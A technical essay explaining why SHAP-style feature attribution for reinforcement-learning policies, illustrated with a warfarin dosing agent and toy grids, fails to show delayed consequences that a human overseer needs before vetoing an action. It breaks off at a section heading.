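# Why feature attribution fails for policies with delayed consequences, and what an overseer needs to veto an action

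## Policies that act over time, and methods that score their inputs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over a sequence of steps. Researchers have used it to play video games, steer balloons through the stratosphere and control fusion reactors. The agent's learned rule is usually stored in a neural network, and nobody can tell the reasons for an action by reading the network's parameters. Feature attribution methods are one family of tools for this problem. They give each input of a model a number for how much it contributed to one output.

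Engineers developed the best-known feature attribution methods for models that make a single prediction, such as naming the animal in a photograph. An agent's action changes the situation it must act in next, and the benefit or harm may come many steps later. This difference matters to an overseer deciding whether to stop an action before it happens.

### A dosing policy

Warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, is a convenient example. Too much causes bleeding and too little lets clots form, so doctors follow its effect with a blood test, the International Normalized Ratio (INR), and for most purposes aim for a result between 2 and 3. In *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, Petch, Nelson and colleagues (2024) used the records of 22,502 patients with an irregular heart rhythm to train an agent to recommend dose changes.

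At each clinic visit, the agent receives a *state*, a description of the current situation. In the simpler of Petch and colleagues' two models, the state contains the current and earlier INR results and warfarin doses. The agent then picks an *action*, here one of seven options ranging from a dose cut of more than 20% to an increase of more than 20%, including no change. The patient takes the chosen dose, and the agent receives a new state at the next visit. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action, or a probability for each action, in a given state.

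The *reward* is a number that scores what happened. Petch and colleagues gave 1 for every day with the INR in range and 0 for every other day, filling in the days between tests by linear interpolation. In *An Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Model for Warfarin Maintenance Dosing*, Anzabi Zadeh, Street and Thomas (2024) penalised the INR's squared distance from 2.5 and weighted later days more heavily, so an INR drifting towards the edge of the range scores worse than one drifting back to the middle.

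What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from a given step on. In the notation of Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Patients differ in diet, genes and other medicines, so the same dose can lead to different returns. A *value function* therefore gives an average: $v^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The warfarin agent estimates the second quantity for each dose change and recommends the one with the highest estimate, leaving out changes that the doctors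 in the records would hardly ever have made in such a state.

### Why the consequences come late

Warfarin reduces the liver's output of new clotting factors but does not affect those already in the blood. Because these have to run down first, a dose change takes at least three to seven days to reach its full effect (Nutescu, Burnett and colleagues, 2016, *Pharmacology of anticoagulants used in the treatment of venous thromboembolism*). The INR begins to change sooner, after 24 to 36 hours according to *Warfarin Dosing and Time Required to Reach Therapeutic International Normalized Ratio*, but an early reading is a poor guide to where it will settle.

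In an invented example comparing two dose increases, the patient's INR is 1.8, a little low, and the discount factor is 0.9 per day. A moderate increase brings the INR into range on day 4 and keeps it there through day 7, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the return for the week is about 2.51. A large increase works faster but then overshoots, so the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the return is about 1.54. Anyone who added up the discounted rewards on day 3, 4 or 5 would prefer the large increase, because the moderate one doesn't move ahead until day 6.

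Overshooting is a *delayed consequence*, an effect of an action that appears only after further steps. Such an effect often depends on later actions too. A doctor who tests the patient on day 4 and reduces the dose may prevent the overshoot, and the large increase would then have been a reasonable choice.

An agent that learns from rewards thus has to work out which of its earlier actions produced them. This is the *credit assignment problem*, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for the delay. Sometimes an action leads to a reward only if the right actions follow, as when an agent in a maze picks up a key that will open a door much later. In other cases the outcome is more or less settled at once but appears late, and the agent's actions in between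 have little effect on it. The second case makes learning harder because most methods give more credit to recent actions, so they can reinforce actions that happened to come just before the reward.

A widely used algorithm, Q-learning, deals with delay by passing information backwards. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action, and after every step it replaces the old estimate with a weighted average of that estimate and a target $y$:

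$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,y, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, $b$ runs over the actions available there, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The estimate for today's action moves towards today's reward plus the discounted estimate for the best action tomorrow. A reward on day 6 first changes the estimate for day 5, then on a later pass the estimate for day 4, and eventually the estimate for day 1.

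After training, a single number represents everything that may follow an action. Pignatelli and colleagues describe values as turning a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. This is very useful for choosing a dose, but it also means that the trained network computes its output from today's inputs alone, and that the output does not list the days on which the INR is likely to be out of range.

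### Three ways to score an input

A *feature* is one of the numbers that make up the input, such as the latest INR or the brightness of a pixel. The arithmetic of the scoring methods is easiest to follow on a very small policy. In this example, a controller opens a valve only if two features are both 1. The first means that the pressure is high, and the second means that the outlet is clear. The policy's output $f(x_1,x_2)$ is 1 for "open" and 0 for "keep shut". Both features are currently 1, so the valve opens.

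**Gradients.** *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so the size of each weight shows how much that input matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the output with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass computes them all. Their absolute values, drawn over the image, form a *saliency map*, which shows the pixels where a small change would shift the output the most.

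One can extend the valve policy smoothly as $f = x_1x_2$. The derivative with respect to each feature is the value of the other, so both features score 1 in the present state. If both features were 0, both would score 0, even though together they would be the entire reason the valve stays shut.

**Occlusion and blurring.** A second approach removes part of the input, runs the model again and records how far the output moves. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered up portions of a photograph to find which parts of the scene a classifier depended on. A grey square, though, brings edges and a colour of its own into the picture. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, remark that it might make a classifier more confident that it has an elephant in front of it. They blurred a small region instead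 and scored each location $(i,j)$ in the frame at time $t$ by

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the latest frame blurred around that location, and $\pi_u$ is the set of raw scores that the network turns into action probabilities. Blurring the ball in the table-tennis game Pong gives the policy less certain information about the ball's position. Applying the same method to the network's value estimate gives a second map.

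For the valve, removing a feature could mean setting it to 0. Setting either feature to 0 shuts the valve, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 2, even though the output only went from 0 to 1, because removing features one at a time counts their joint effect twice.

The third approach uses **Shapley values**, a method from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together. Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. Any two parties form a majority and no party has one alone, so all three have a Shapley value of one third, even though one holds only 2 seats.

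Let $F$ be the set of players and $v(C)$ the payoff that a subset $C$ obtains by itself. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what $i$ adds by joining $C$, and the fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $C$ come before $i$. So the formula gives $i$'s average marginal contribution over all joining orders.

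To explain a model, the method treats the features as players and defines $v(C)$ as the expected output when only the features in $C$ are known. It draws values for the unknown features from a *reference distribution*. Suppose that each of the valve's features is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the other. The valve opens with probability 1/4 when neither feature is known, 1/2 when one is known to be 1, and 1 when both are known to be 1. A feature that joins first therefore adds 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and a feature that joins second adds 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Each feature's score is the average of the two, 3/8. The scores sum to 3/4, which is the difference between the actual output, 1, and the average output, 1/4.

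Scores can be negative. If the pressure is high and the outlet is blocked, the first feature gets +1/8 and the second gets −3/8. Their sum, −1/4, is again the actual output minus the average output. Scores also depend on the reference distribution. In a plant where each feature is 1 nine times out of ten, the valve is usually open, so each score in the original state drops from 3/8 to 0.095 even though the policy is the same.

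Shapley values are appealing largely because they are provably the only scores that satisfy four conditions at once: the scores add up to the total difference; scores for a weighted sum of games are the weighted sums of the scores; players who always contribute equally score equally; and a player who never contributes scores zero. But the number of subsets to evaluate doubles with every added feature, and twenty features already require more than a million (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*), so in practice people approximate the scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of approximation methods with a software package that works on almost any model.

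### From photographs to learned controllers

Researchers extended saliency maps from classifiers to agents within about two years. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) presented a game-playing network with two streams, one for the value of a state and one for the relative merit of each action. The paper used the gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues to show which parts of the screen affected each stream. Greydanus and colleagues found such gradient maps hard to interpret, so they used blurring instead.

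Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent was lining up this shot, the map highlighted the area around its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine against a fully predictable opponent. They may well be right, but the map is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the method blurs only the latest frame and the network has a memory of earlier ones. We would also expect a low score for the ball if the agent had already computed the ball's path from those earlier frames.

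Similarly, applied researchers at first ran the SHAP package directly on an agent's policy or value function without examining what the resulting numbers mean for an agent that acts repeatedly, as Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers work up to 2024, Saulières (2026) counts 32 papers that draw saliency maps for agents and 13 that use SHAP to explain agents' choices of action. The SHAP papers include one on traffic lights and one on emergency control of power grids.

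Later work continues in the same direction. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies gradients and SHAP to a controller for industrial compressed air. Its plots break a single decision down into contributions from inputs such as pressure. *ReShap* (2026) computes SHAP scores for every state a trained policy visits, as one step in building a simpler substitute for the policy, such as a decision tree.

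### One proposed action

Of these products, the single-decision plot is closest to what an *overseer* might have on screen. An overseer is a person or system that watches an agent and can stop its actions. A *veto* is the decision to block a proposed action before the agent carries it out.

Suppose the warfarin agent proposes a dose increase of more than 20% for the patient with an INR of 1.8, and a pharmacist has to approve it. Conventional dosing protocols are often printed tables that match INR values to dose changes, so the pharmacist could look up the proposal and see the rule behind it. Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues distilled their network into such a table because a deep network gives the clinician nothing comparable to check. A SHAP plot might show the pharmacist that the low INR pushed strongly towards a large increase and that the previous dose pushed slightly against it.

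Those scores are for the choice of action, not for its result or a forecast of that result. The pharmacist is worried about the overshoot, but no sign of it is visible yet. The INR will barely move before tomorrow, the full effect will take most of a week, and in routine care the next test is commonly a week away. Waiting for the evidence amounts to approving the dose, while a mistaken veto leaves the patient at risk of clots. The pharmacist has to decide today, from the current state, the proposed dose and whatever explanation comes with it.

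## What an attribution explains: the action, the result or the forecast

The SHAP plot on the pharmacist's screen divides up the choice of a dose among the features of the current state. The same formula could instead divide up the return that follows, or the agent's estimate of that return, and the scores may be quite different. Beechey and colleagues call these three targets behaviour, outcomes and predictions. In their framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), the players are always the features of the current state, but each target has its own payoff.

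### Three payoffs

The *characteristic function* gives the payoff for each subset $C$ of the features. A policy needs a complete state as input, so the analyst must decide how the agent would act with only some of the features. SVERL averages over all states that match the visible features, weighting each by how often the agent is in it.

*Behaviour attribution* explains the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Its characteristic function is

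$$\tilde\pi^a_s(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

Here $s_C$ stands for the visible feature values, and $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s'$, given those values. If $C$ is empty, the formula gives the overall frequency of the action. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other rule using only the features in $C$ approximates the original policy with a lower mean squared error. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the average action replaces the probability.

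*Outcome attribution* explains the return that the agent obtains from $s$:

$$\tilde v^\pi_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[G_t \mid S_t = s\right]$$

The policy $\mu$ uses the probabilities $\tilde\pi^a_s(C)$ whenever the agent is in $s$ and follows $\pi$ in all other states. A feature therefore gets a score only if hiding it changes what the agent does and that change affects the return.

*Prediction attribution* explains an estimate of the return, $\hat v^\pi(s)$, which may come from the agent's own value network or from an outside observer:

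$$\hat v^\pi_s(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat v^\pi(s')$$

In this third formula the agent's conduct never changes. Hiding a feature only makes the forecast vaguer.

For the warfarin patient, the outcome score of the previous INR reflects how much worse the coming weeks would go if the agent chose today's dose without knowing it. Its prediction score reflects how much it changes the forecast if the dosing stays the same.

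### A grid where North is always best

Beechey and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference with a grid of four squares. States 1 and 2 form the lower row ($y=1$), states 3 and 4 form the upper row ($y=2$), and the goal lies above them. The agent starts in state 1 or 2 with equal probability. Every move gives a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal adds 10, and there is no discounting. Moving North is optimal in every state and gives a return of 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row.

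Suppose an analyst applies Shapley values to the value of going North in state 1. With both coordinates hidden, the agent is equally likely to be in any of the four states, so the estimate is (8 + 8 + 9 + 9)/4 = 8.5. Revealing $y=1$ first leaves states 1 and 2 and lowers the estimate to 8, a change of −0.5. Revealing $x=1$ first leaves states 1 and 3, and the estimate stays at 8.5. Revealing $y=1$ next lowers it to 8, again a change of −0.5. So $y$ scores −0.5 and $x$ scores 0.

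The −0.5 only reflects that the lower row is one move further from the goal. The agent goes North whether or not it has access to the $y$ coordinate, and the return from state 1 is 8 either way, so behaviour attribution and outcome attribution both give $y$ a score of zero. An overseer could easily misread the −0.5 as a sign that $y$ is a reason not to go North.

A score of zero for a feature's effect on behaviour is not evidence that the action is good. *ReShap* includes a Ms. Pac-Man agent that took the same action throughout the recorded games. Its SHAP scores were negligible for every feature, as they would be for any constant policy, good or bad.

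### Two squares that force a move

Attributions of the value function can also be zero for features that matter a great deal. Beechey and colleagues consider a tic-tac-toe agent that plays X perfectly against a perfect opponent. A loss gives −1 and a draw gives 0, and every game ends in a draw. In one position, the opponent threatens to complete a line, and the agent will lose unless it takes the bottom-centre square.

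Every state the agent reaches has a value of 0, so the average over any group of these states is also 0, and all nine squares get a prediction score of 0. Outcome attribution gives the highest scores to the two squares that hold the opponent's marks, because if the agent could not see them, it would choose from a mixture of the moves it makes in other positions, and some of those would lose the game.

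So a perfectly accurate value function can yield an empty explanation when only one move avoids defeat. The action values behind it are 0 for the bottom-centre square and −1 for every other move, which would give an overseer a reason to veto any move but the block. Outcome scores do not provide a comparison between moves either, because they compare the policy with a less informed version of itself rather than the proposed action with an alternative.

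### One road sign, three sets of scores

In the extended paper, Beechey and colleagues apply all three definitions to a vehicle that navigates by road signs. Each sign has two features, the direction and distance to the destination. The first sign points right and gives 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by routes of equal length, but a wrong turn at the second takes the vehicle off the map and ends the trip. Each move subtracts 1 from the return and arrival adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

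Computing the scores requires an assumption about how the vehicle acts when part of the sign is hidden. Beechey and colleagues compare two possibilities. Agent A follows the arrow if it is visible and otherwise turns at random. Agent B can use either the arrow or the distance, and turns at random only if both are hidden.

At the first junction, seeing the whole sign raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1. For agent A, the arrow alone produces this increase, so direction scores 0.5 and distance scores 0. For agent B, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.25.

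The return from the first junction is 8 whichever way the vehicle turns, so neither feature gets credit for it. At the second junction, a random turn has an expected return of (9 − 1)/2 = 4, which leaves 5 of the 9 to divide between the features. The forecast averages 8.5 over the two junctions. Either feature is enough to identify the junction, so each gets half of the difference between this average and the forecast at that junction.

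| Junction | Target | Agent A: direction | Agent A: distance | Agent B: direction | Agent B: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Return | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Forecast of the return | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | Return | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
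| Second | Forecast of the return | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For agent B at the first junction, the distance gets a score of +0.25, 0 or −0.25, depending on the target. All three scores are correct, but the +0.25 is not evidence that the sign helped the vehicle arrive sooner. Even if covering the sign changed the route, it would not make the trip longer.

The choice between agents A and B is harder because they make the same turns when the signs are complete, so watching them drive would not distinguish them. SVERL's averaging gives the scores of agent B, even if the vehicle's software reads only the arrow, because on this route the distance is as good a clue to the junction as the arrow is. Filling in the hidden features independently of the visible ones would give such a vehicle the scores of agent A, but only by presenting it with signs that do not exist on the route. An overseer who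 suspects that the distance reading is faulty could infer from SVERL's score of 0.25 that the fault could affect the turn, when in this vehicle it could not.

### When more information lowers the return

Outcome scores can also be negative. In another of Beechey and colleagues' grids, the agent starts in one of two neighbouring squares, 1 and 2. The best move from square 1 is East into square 2, and from there the agent goes North through squares 3 and 4 to the goal.

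Suppose the agent is in square 2. With both coordinates hidden, it goes North with probability 6/7, the overall frequency of that move, and its expected return is 6.83. With access only to $y$, it could be in square 1 or square 2, so East becomes more likely. The probability of going North falls to 2/3 and the expected return to 6.5. Access to $x$ makes North certain and raises the expected return to 7. The resulting scores are about +0.33 for $x$ and −0.17 for $y$.

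Beechey and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated taxi. Before the taxi picks up its passenger, the destination has a negative outcome score. An agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to set off towards the destination with an empty taxi.

Even a correct account of the chosen action can mislead about the return. In one state of another grid, $x$ contributes more than $y$ to the probability of the best move, but both contribute equally to the return because $x$ also raises the probability of the worst move. A behaviour plot for one action doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the other actions, which may matter more for safety.

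*BXRL* (2026) points out that outcome attribution measures only how useful a feature is for making decisions, so a feature with a large role in the environment's dynamics can still score zero. Suppose an illness makes bleeding more likely at every dose but does not change which dose the agent picks. Its outcome score would be zero, but its prediction score would probably be negative. The pharmacist would want to know about the illness, although the prediction score would describe the patient's prospects and not the merits of the dose.

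### SHAP scores read as reasons for success

Much of the applied literature did not make these distinctions. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Nabil and Song, 2020) trained a policy to fly a small drone past obstacles, using a depth image and readings such as speed and distance to the goal. The paper then applied a SHAP method to the policy network. The explanations were meant for users who want to know why the drone turned right and not left, and for designers who want to improve the network.

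These are behaviour scores. They might show that an obstacle on the left of the image pushed the steering to the right, but they cannot show whether the turn was sharp enough to avoid a collision. The trained policy succeeded in about 75% of simulated flights, and the method would produce the same kind of plot for a turn in a failed flight.

*Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) describes a traffic-light study in which researchers used SHAP to see that the controller was making reasonable decisions. This is true in the limited sense that SHAP can show that a long queue makes a green light more likely, as a traffic engineer would hope. Whether the queues get shorter depends on the traffic in the following minutes, and the scores contain no information about that.

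Other researchers, including some who worked on the emergency control of power grids, applied SHAP to the value function. According to Beechey and colleagues, this produced a form of prediction attribution that treats the features as independent. The grid and tic-tac-toe examples show that such scores may have nothing to do with the agent's choices or how well it performs.

Running SHAP on the number of the chosen action causes another problem. If 1 stands for North, 2 for East and 3 for South, hiding a feature may produce the average of 1 and 3, which is 2, or East, even though the agent would choose East in neither case. Running SHAP on the probability of each action avoids this.

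The confusion persists. *ReShap* (November 2026) describes SVERL in its introduction as an application of SHAP to the outputs of value functions, which is the practice the 2023 paper criticised.

Behaviour scores are still useful. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* plots SHAP scores against each feature's values to check whether the compressed-air controller responds to them in a physically plausible way. An implausible response would be a good reason to look more closely, but the check only examines behaviour, so finding a plausible response doesn't establish what that response leads to.

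### Importance and return in six simulated tasks

Behaviour scores might still be a good practical guide to performance, even if they measure something else. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six simulated control tasks. One was to land a spacecraft on the moon, and the other five were to move different robots forward as fast as possible.

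For each trained agent, they computed SHAP scores in 1,000 states and averaged the absolute values to get one importance figure per sensor reading. Then they hid one reading at a time by fixing it at its average value, and ran the agent for 100 episodes. If importance tracks performance, hiding a more important reading should lower the return more, so the correlation between importance and return should be close to −1.

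| Task | Sensor readings | Return with all readings | Correlation of importance with return after hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 354 | −0.909 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 279 | −0.829 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,470 | −0.687 |
| Ant | 27 | 5,967 | −0.557 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 12,098 | −0.530 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3,660 | −0.036 |

The correlation is strong in the two simplest tasks and moderate in three others. In HalfCheetah, importance scores account for only 28% of the variation in return, which means that many low-scoring readings matter more than high-scoring ones.

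The relationship disappears in Hopper, a one-legged robot, where hiding any of the 11 readings caused almost the same collapse. Engelhardt and colleagues then trained new agents that lacked one reading from the start, and most of these reached a return of around 3,000 or more. Most of the readings are therefore not essential to the task, even though the original agent failed when any one of them was hidden.

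Recordings of the failures suggest why. When hiding a low-scoring reading ruined the return, the robot had typically fallen over or reached a position that ends the episode. SHAP measures how much a reading changes the motor commands on average. A small change in the commands at the wrong moment is enough to make a barely balanced robot fall, but the score stays small because the change was small. This is a problem for oversight because the actions that most need a veto are often those where a small difference leads to an irreversible failure.

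Two other results matter to anyone who uses importance scores to decide which inputs to monitor. Hiding several readings together often caused a complete breakdown, even when hiding each one alone had made little difference. When the angle of its front segment was hidden, the Swimmer agent did very well in some episodes and stopped moving in others, so its average return was not typical of either kind of episode.

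Engelhardt and colleagues also warn against reading a change in the sign of a SHAP score during an episode as a change in whether the input helps or hinders. In Swimmer, the score of one velocity reading swings abruptly from positive to negative because the motor command reverses, and the scores have to add up to the difference between the command and its average.

Each correlation in the experiment is based on only 8 to 27 readings. Fixing a reading at its average can also create inputs that the agent never met in training, and these may themselves have caused some of the falls. The importance figures are averages over many states, so even the correlation of −0.909 for Swimmer is little guide to how far to trust the plot for a single action. Using the return as the payoff would address the question more directly, but Engelhardt and colleagues left this for later because it requires so much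 computation.

### How far the computation reaches

This takes considerable computation, because each subset's value may itself be an average over every state. Beechey and colleagues came close to the practical limit with a game of Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board with two mines, which has 16 features and about 175,000 states. That makes 65,536 subsets and, in the worst case, more than 11 billion terms for a single explanation. For the outcome scores, they had to estimate the returns from sampled games.

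Outcome attribution can add information where intuition fails. In two successive positions, one numbered square had by far the highest score for both behaviour and outcome. Several numbers on the board could be used to locate the first mine, but only this one could be used to locate the second. The prediction scores followed a cruder pattern, positive for opened squares and negative for unopened ones, because a more open board usually means less uncertainty.

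Some unopened squares with mines under them had negative outcome scores. A natural explanation is that the agent becomes more likely to open a square when it can observe that the square is unopened. Beechey and colleagues checked this by computing a separate set of behaviour scores, which supported it. Their caution is understandable, because in the 2023 paper they had swapped the contributions of the taxi's two coordinates and given a convincing explanation of the wrong result. They attribute the misreading to looking at a few terms of the Shapley sum instead of the whole. Since the inventors of the method made this mistake, a busy overseer could make it too.

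For larger problems, Beechey and Şimşek introduced an approximation called FastSVERL in November 2025. It replaces the sums with neural networks:

1. The first network learns to reproduce the policy's action probabilities while random subsets of the features are masked. Many states look the same once masked, so the best it can do is to output their average, which is the behaviour payoff defined above.
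2. For outcome scores, a further network learns the return that the agent would get with those features hidden in the state under explanation. A single network covers all combinations of states and subsets, because treating each as a separate learning problem would be hopeless.
3. The last network learns to output the Shapley values of a state directly. Its training pushes the scores of the features in any subset to add up to that subset's payoff as closely as possible, and a final correction makes the total exact.

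Beechey and Şimşek checked the method on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute the true values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for all three networks. This is encouraging, but a mean squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1, which would be large relative to scores of 0.25 like those in the road-sign example. Errors in the earlier networks also carried over into the final scores. A variant that replaces the first network with single random samples avoided this carry-over for behaviour scores and halved the training time.

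With 15 features and more than 100,000 states, it was still just feasible to compute exact scores for behaviour and prediction, but not for outcome. Beechey and Şimşek then moved to boards with 24 to 36 features and, in the largest case, at least 280 billion states. Training the final network for behaviour took between 700,000 and 800,000 updates on each of these boards, so the number of updates barely grew with board size.

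Nobody can check the accuracy of the scores on boards that large. The training loss measures how well the last network fits the approximations of the earlier ones. For outcome scores, this loss rose from 0.16 on the smallest of the three large boards to 0.76 on the largest. Even perfect scores would leave some loss, because a sum of separate contributions cannot reproduce the interactions between features. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise is error.

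Agents that continue to learn are also harder to explain. When Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside an agent, errors in the prediction scores jumped as the policy improved quickly. The errors stayed fairly low only when they updated the explanation networks at least ten times for every policy update.

FastSVERL's guarantees also apply only to states that the policy visits, and its networks train most often on the common ones. An overseer is more likely to need an explanation when the agent is in an unusual situation, where the approximation has had the least training.

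## Credit spread over time

Better approximations would not solve the pharmacist's problem, because even an exact behaviour score carries no information about what a dose will do next week. The example of the small valve controller proves this.

### Two plants, one set of scores

The controller opens its valve when the pressure is high and the outlet is clear. Suppose the same policy runs two plants that are identical except for how the run ends, 20 steps after the valve opens. In plant A the batch turns out well and the reward is +10, while in plant B the batch spoils and the reward is −100. Neither plant gives any reward before then. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 20 steps away is multiplied by $0.99^{20} \approx 0.818$, so opening the valve is worth 8.18 in plant A and −81.8 in plant B.

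Behaviour attribution gives the same scores in both plants, for these reasons:

1. The payoff of a subset of features depends only on the policy's action probabilities and on how often the agent is in each state. No reward appears in the formula.
2. The policy stays fixed, and the final reward is not one of its inputs. Changing that reward therefore leaves the action probabilities as they were in every state.
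3. How often the agent is in each state depends on where it starts, how the environment responds and what the policy does. Changing the reward at the end affects none of these.

Every subset of features therefore has the same payoff in both plants, and each feature scores 3/8 in both. Gradients and occlusion use only the policy, so their scores don't change either.

Plants A and B have identical behaviour scores and opposite results, so even an overseer skilled at reading the scores could not tell from them which plant they are looking at. This is a stronger claim than that the scores are a poor guide to the return.

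Outcome attribution does distinguish plant A from plant B. If keeping the valve shut returns 0 and the state comes up only once, the expected return with some features hidden is the probability of opening the valve times 8.18 in plant A, or times −81.8 in plant B. Each feature then scores about 3.07 in A and −30.7 in B. But someone has to know or estimate the return before computing these scores, and the overseer lacked that estimate.

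Real consequences often change the later states as well as the rewards, and then the third premise fails. The behaviour scores may change as a result, but the change doesn't help an overseer tell a good outcome from a bad one. If the pressure is high with probability $p$ and the outlet is clear with probability $q$, independently, the score of the pressure feature is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)(1+q)$. If opening the valve makes high pressure rarer in the following weeks, so that $p$ falls from 1/2 to 1/4 while $q$ stays at 1/2, the score rises from 3/8 to 9/16. It could rise this way whether opening the valve relieved the pressure as intended or burst a pipe and emptied the system.

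Adding up the scores over a whole run does not help either. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour scores for a given action always average to zero over the states the policy visits. In the valve example with four equally common states, the pressure feature's scores for opening are +3/8, +1/8, −3/8 and −1/8, which sum to zero. Prediction scores also average to zero. Outcome scores need not, but Beechey and colleagues leave open whether the average of those scores means anything useful.

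### What training leaves in the policy

If training covered the harm and the agent learned from it, the agent's choice to open the valve is a sign that opening it is safe. Agents get their policies from rewards, so one trained in plant B would have learned to keep the valve shut. An overseer is there mainly for cases where training didn't cover the harm or the agent didn't learn from it.

Training may leave out the harm altogether. The reward in Petch and colleagues' warfarin study depends only on the INR, so the agent could not have learned to avoid a side effect that leaves the INR unchanged. A controller trained in plant A and then moved to plant B would have the same problem.

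Agents can also fail to learn from a reward they do receive. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, built a task with 100 two-way choices in which only the first choice affects the final reward. The right choice raises that reward by 1 on average, but random noise with a standard deviation of 10 hides the difference. Over 1,000 runs, the widely used learning algorithm PPO found the right choice in about 5% of cases, and the older REINFORCE in about 58%. The task is deliberately hard, but many medical decisions also involve early actions with modest, noisy and late effects.

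Discounting sets another limit, even for an agent that learns perfectly. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a loss of 100 that comes 500 steps later counts for about 0.66 now. An agent following its objective should therefore accept an immediate reward of 1 that leads to this loss, and its behaviour scores would look the same as if the loss did not exist.

Even when training has gone well, the attribution scores show little of what the agent learned about consequences. Two controllers can have the same policy, and therefore the same scores, when one opens the valve for a final reward of 10 and the other for a final reward of 1,000. The overseer has to assume that the training was good, although the explanation was supposed to help check this.

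### Three sightings of a warning

Several steps may also share the influence on a late result. Suppose a warning light comes on at three steps, and the agent presses a stop button each time it sees the light and never otherwise. In one factory, a single press saves the machine, so any one sighting is enough. In another, the machine needs three presses, so the agent has to see the light every time. Saving the machine is worth 1 in both factories.

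| | One press is enough | Three presses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if one sighting is missing | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from one sighting alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each sighting | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The Shapley values are equal because each sighting is equally likely to join first, second or third. In the one-press factory, the first sighting to join adds 1 and the others add nothing. In the three-press factory, only the last to join adds anything.

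An overseer who blocks one press does no harm in the one-press factory but destroys the machine in the other. Reading a Shapley value of 1/3 as a third of the damage would be wrong in both factories, because Shapley values divide a total among the steps, while a veto removes one action and leaves the others in place.

Removing one sighting at a time correctly measures the effect of a single veto, but not the combined effect of several. In the one-press factory, all three sightings score 0, which wrongly suggests that none of them helped save the machine. An overseer who therefore blocked all three presses would lose the machine.

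### Hiding a feature in one state only

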